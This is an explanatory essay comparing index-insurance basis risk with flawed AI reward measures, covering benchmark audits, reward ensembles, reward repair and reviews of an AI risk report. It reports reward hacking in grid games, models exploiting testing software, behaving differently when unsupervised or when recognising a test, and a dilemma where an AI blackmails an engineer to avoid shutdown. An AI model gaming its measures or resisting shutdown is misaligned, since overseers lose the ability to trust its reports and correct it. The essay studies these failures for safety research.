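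Every index with basis risk would fail the same standard, since some season will bring a larger payout for a smaller loss. This does little damage in insurance because nobody can search through possible seasons and pick that one.

### Other differences

People can measure a crop loss if they are willing to pay for the measurement. By contrast, Wang and colleagues treat the true objective of an AI system as unobserved. Truthfulness, helpfulness and safety all depend on context, and no instrument measures them.

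Some AI tasks can be scored more directly, much as an insurer could weigh a harvest instead of relying on an index. A computer can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. But these checks are narrow. Checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound argument, so the check is adequate only for someone who doesn't rely on the reasoning.

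Errors in the measurement also harm different people in the two fields. In both, whoever chooses the measurement may suffer little when it is wrong, but a farmer can usually stop buying the insurance. In the traffic simulation, the drivers behind the stopped car had not agreed to the use of average speed and had no contract they could cancel. The farmer's loss is also limited to the crop, the premium and any debt taken on because of the insurance. The guarantees described above set no such limit on what an AI system might do in situations the base policy never reached.

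Both fields use one number for many people. An area index leaves out idiosyncratic losses, and Wang and his co-authors describe a similar problem with ratings, which combine the varied values of many people into a single score. Borrowing the formula for basis risk, one could write:

person's own judgement − score = (person's judgement − average judgement) + (average judgement − score)

A better scoring model reduces only the second part. Suppose half of users value a blunt answer at 10 and a gentle one at 0, and the other half the reverse. Both kinds of answer are worth 5 on average, so even a perfect measure of the average can't show which one a particular user wants. Neighbours with different crop losses can share money afterwards, but a user who got the wrong kind of answer gains nothing when someone else gets the right one.

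Finally, the measure and the behaviour can both change in AI training. Wang and his co-authors describe how AI systems and the models that score them adapt to one another, and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Insurance has a slower version of this, although the rainfall itself does not respond to the rules. US officials changed the rules of the pasture programme after ranchers had spent years looking for the most profitable months to insure.

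## What does the insurance record suggest for AI objectives?

Insurers, donors and researchers have found ways to detect a poor index and limit the harm it does. Six of these practices have counterparts in AI, and AI researchers arrived at several of them independently. Recommendations that go further than the AI evidence are inferences from the insurance record.

### Comparing the score with real outcomes

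The most basic check on an index is to compare its payouts with measured losses. For AI systems that write code, the score usually comes from automated tests, but the outcome that matters is whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept the change.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, made this comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised 34 percent to 50 percent.

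Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. But the AI models had only one attempt, while human programmers can revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

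Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into the test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks with criteria written by maintainers. Some criteria are compulsory, and a change that fails one of these scores zero. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but the maintainer's criteria ruled out this approach because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest.

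In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, and the best score at launch was 45.5 percent. The benchmark is still a proxy, since maintainers write the criteria in advance and software and AI models apply them. One inference from the insurance record is that such a benchmark should be checked regularly by asking maintainers to review a sample of high-scoring changes, much as researchers weigh crops to check satellite estimates. Another is that the check should be repeated for each new AI system, because training can change how well a score tracks the outcome.

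The comparison with a harvest fails because code quality is partly a matter of opinion. Two people can weigh the same sack of maize and agree, but METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Checking also takes a lot of work if it requires a new benchmark. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours for the original 150, while METR's smaller comparison needed only four paid reviewers.

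### Reporting the failures that an average hides

An insurer can pay out a reasonable amount on average and still fail farmers in the worst seasons. Average accuracy can hide failures in AI systems too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four versions of the same problem. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

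| Model | One answer correct | Same question correct four times | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had been scattered at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only 49 percent of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

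If a model gets a question wrong only some of the time, its failures resemble idiosyncratic losses. One user may be unlucky while another is not, and asking again may help. Failures on a question the model always gets wrong are more like covariate losses, because they affect every user who asks. Changing models may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle.

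People would also find the stricter standard hard to meet. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each group to four people, and all four answered correctly on 86 of the 136 questions (63 percent). The five best models answered 94 to 98 percent of questions correctly on all four attempts. The comparison is rough because it compares four different people with one model answering four times.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Similarly, a set of seasons chosen because earlier contracts failed in them would not show how often a new contract will fail. The measure also counts every mistake equally. The insurance record suggests that developers should weight failures by the harm they cause, just as semi-variance gives large losses more weight, but they would first need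 records of that harm.

Testing a model repeatedly takes less time than waiting for droughts. The whole exam requires only 3,264 answers. Rare failures take more tests to rule out, since after 3,000 answers without a failure, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Researchers often don't report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

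### Testing on cases that did not shape the measure

An index can fit past losses by chance, so designers test it on records they did not use to fit it. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system on cases that resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with older Claude models. Their test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

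Training the models directly on similar dilemmas improved their test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the models had not faced the dilemmas themselves in that training. Without the separate audits, the direct training would have looked more successful than it was.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows that the test itself can be faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI once estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check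 one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

METR's reviewers had found less of this. They looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because METR's sample was small and came from three projects, and OpenAI's finding applies only to the tests it audited.

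A new benchmark can show whether progress on an old one carries over. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model the company trained from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The table compares both models with GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest at the time, using scores from Cognition's two announcements.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
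| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 42.8% |

On the first three benchmarks, SWE-2 looks about as good as GPT-6 Astra, but on the other two it is 19 to 31 points behind. Cognition's training does not seem to be the cause, because SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 4.5 to 6.2 points on every benchmark, including FrontierCode 2.0, which came out after SWE-2. The weakness came with the model Cognition started from, and the easier benchmarks did not show it.

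The Niger study left out one village at a time, but every village had lived through the same seasons. This suggests that AI developers should hold back whole kinds of situation instead of a random selection of similar questions. This is harder than holding back weather records, because an AI system can behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of the company's evidence. Held-back cases also become less useful as developers use the results to choose between systems, so they need regular replacement.

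### Combining measures and correcting mistakes

Some insurance contracts use a second measurement to catch errors in the first. AI developers can do something similar with a reward ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models (models trained to score a system's answers). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this works.

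They studied training that rewards a high score but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty has a strength λ. With ideal training, the chance of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ λ)

If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's probability relative to the others by e^(1/λ). This factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1 but about 55 when λ is 0.25, so a small scoring error can do great damage when the penalty is weak.

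Suppose that each reward model's error has a standard deviation of one point and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of n models then has an error with a standard deviation of:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With five models and independent errors, the standard deviation is 0.45 points. An answer overrated by that amount gains a factor of about 6 when λ is 0.25, instead of 55. If the errors instead have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.77 and the factor is about 22. With 50 such models, the standard deviation would still be 0.71.

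Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble of reward models grows, its results approach those of the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors. Farmers who pool their losses face the same limit. Reward models trained on ratings from the same people may all give high scores to answers that are persuasive but wrong. One inference from insurance is that adding a second measure with a different source of error, such as checking answers against documents, may help more than adding several reward models. Each additional measure costs money to develop and run.

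Another approach is to correct one flawed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts by training a system on a reward written by a person. It then compares the system's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as simple rules or an older system. A person says which behaviour is better, the method uses that judgement to learn a correction to the reward, and the cycle repeats.

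In the earlier traffic simulation, for example, a person would prefer ordinary driving to a blocked slip road, so the correction would lower the reward for blocking it. The method leaves the reward mostly unchanged where it matches people's choices. Where the two differ, it tends to lower the worse behaviour's score rather than raise the better one's. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

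This resembles an insurance audit, but users are less likely to notice a wrong answer than farmers are to notice a failed crop, so the method has to detect suspicious behaviour without relying on them. The experiments simulated people's choices using the true reward, with some random error, so they cannot show how well repair works when people consistently prefer the wrong behaviour. Each round also requires more training, and the system may learn a new way to exploit the corrected reward.

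### Keeping the measurement out of reach

Insurers try to keep policyholders away from rain gauges, but AI systems sometimes have easier access to the tools that measure their performance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite cases in which leading models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied related behaviour in small grid-based games. The model could see or learn from an observed reward, while the researchers tracked a hidden reward for what they wanted. In Boat Race, the aim is to complete laps, but the boat earns observed reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a dangerous square. The hidden reward always penalises crossing it, but the observed reward does so only when a supervisor is present.

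Before training, small open models scored near the minimum on both rewards. The table gives approximate results for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) after training on the observed reward.

| Game and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Best possible hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 | 50 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 40 |
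| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 | 40 |

In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. They learned this so early in training that they never tried a full lap, which would have earned more reward. A longer memory, more detailed feedback and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem in the games where the researchers tried them. The training runs for the largest model stopped before its behaviour had fully settled.

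Neither game allowed the model to tamper with the measurement. The boat did cross the arrow, just as a rancher can buy profitable cover for a winter month without touching a gauge. Hiding or locking the instrument would not help in such cases, because it measures the wrong thing.

The researchers also ran a version of the tomato-watering task described earlier, but only on models they had not trained. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4, while another model scored 5.0 on both. The instructions did not explain the aim of the game, so some models may have accidentally made the plants look watered. The study is therefore much better evidence about poorly chosen rewards than about tampering.

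To make its coding benchmark, FrontierCode, harder to game, Cognition keeps the tasks private, has each task's author try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and asks its coding agent, Devin, to look for ways to cheat. But Cognition also sells coding models and ranks them on this benchmark. Index insurance contracts often rely on an independent calculation agent, which suggests that someone with no stake in the result should run the final test of an AI model.

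Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. The farmers in Churu were able to challenge false weather data only because they could read the instruments. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 of their 544 questions and keeping the rest private.

### Publishing the gap and refusing a poor measure

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models acting against their developers' intentions. In October, METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods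 would detect a higher risk.

A drought contract can likewise look reliable if no serious drought has occurred since it went on sale. Low risk today does not show that the measure would detect a rise in risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on that information.

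Governments and donors can ask an insurer how often farmers with catastrophic losses received nothing. The corresponding figure for AI would be the share of known failures that a developer's checks missed, reported with the number of failures tested. The idea that developers should publish this figure is an inference from the insurance record. Developers could produce some of the failures deliberately, although these might be easier to detect than failures that arise on their own.

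The insurance record also suggests that a developer should decide in advance how many missed failures would make it stop using a measure. Clarke's condition gives farmers such a limit, beyond which they should buy no cover. AI has no equivalent formula, partly because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the warnings against. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified only after the faults had built up.

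Outsiders can't refuse a poor measure the way a farmer can decline an insurance contract. METR, for example, cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Disclosure takes up the developer's staff time and may reveal weaknesses to competitors or attackers. Dropping a familiar benchmark also makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

### When a flawed reward is better than none

A flawed reward still contains information, and the alternative may be worse, so a developer could respond to this evidence by rejecting too many measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got good results from rewards that had caused bad behaviour when used alone, and needed fewer human comparisons than methods that discarded those rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden reward rose from near the minimum to about 25, even though training had created a gap between the two rewards. This isn't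 reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the trained system did better than the base policy.

Carter and Chiu compare an insurance contract with no contract, or with the same money in cash, rather than with perfect insurance. By inference, a developer should compare a system trained on a flawed reward with the base policy and with the next best use of the same budget. If the reward is weak, a little training may be better than none or a lot, just as a farmer with a poor index may do best with a little cover. Past a certain amount of training, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward no longer guarantees improvement.

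The answer also depends on the worst outcomes. Suppose training raises an assistant's share of useful answers from 50 to 95 percent, but gives each answer a one in 10,000 chance of deleting the user's files. If a deletion does as much harm as 1,000 useful answers do good, the expected harm per request equals the benefit of 0.1 useful answers. The gain is 0.45, so the training is worthwhile. If a deletion is ten times as harmful, the expected harm rises to 1 and the user would be better off with the untrained assistant. The trained assistant would score higher in both cases on a test that records only the share of useful answers.
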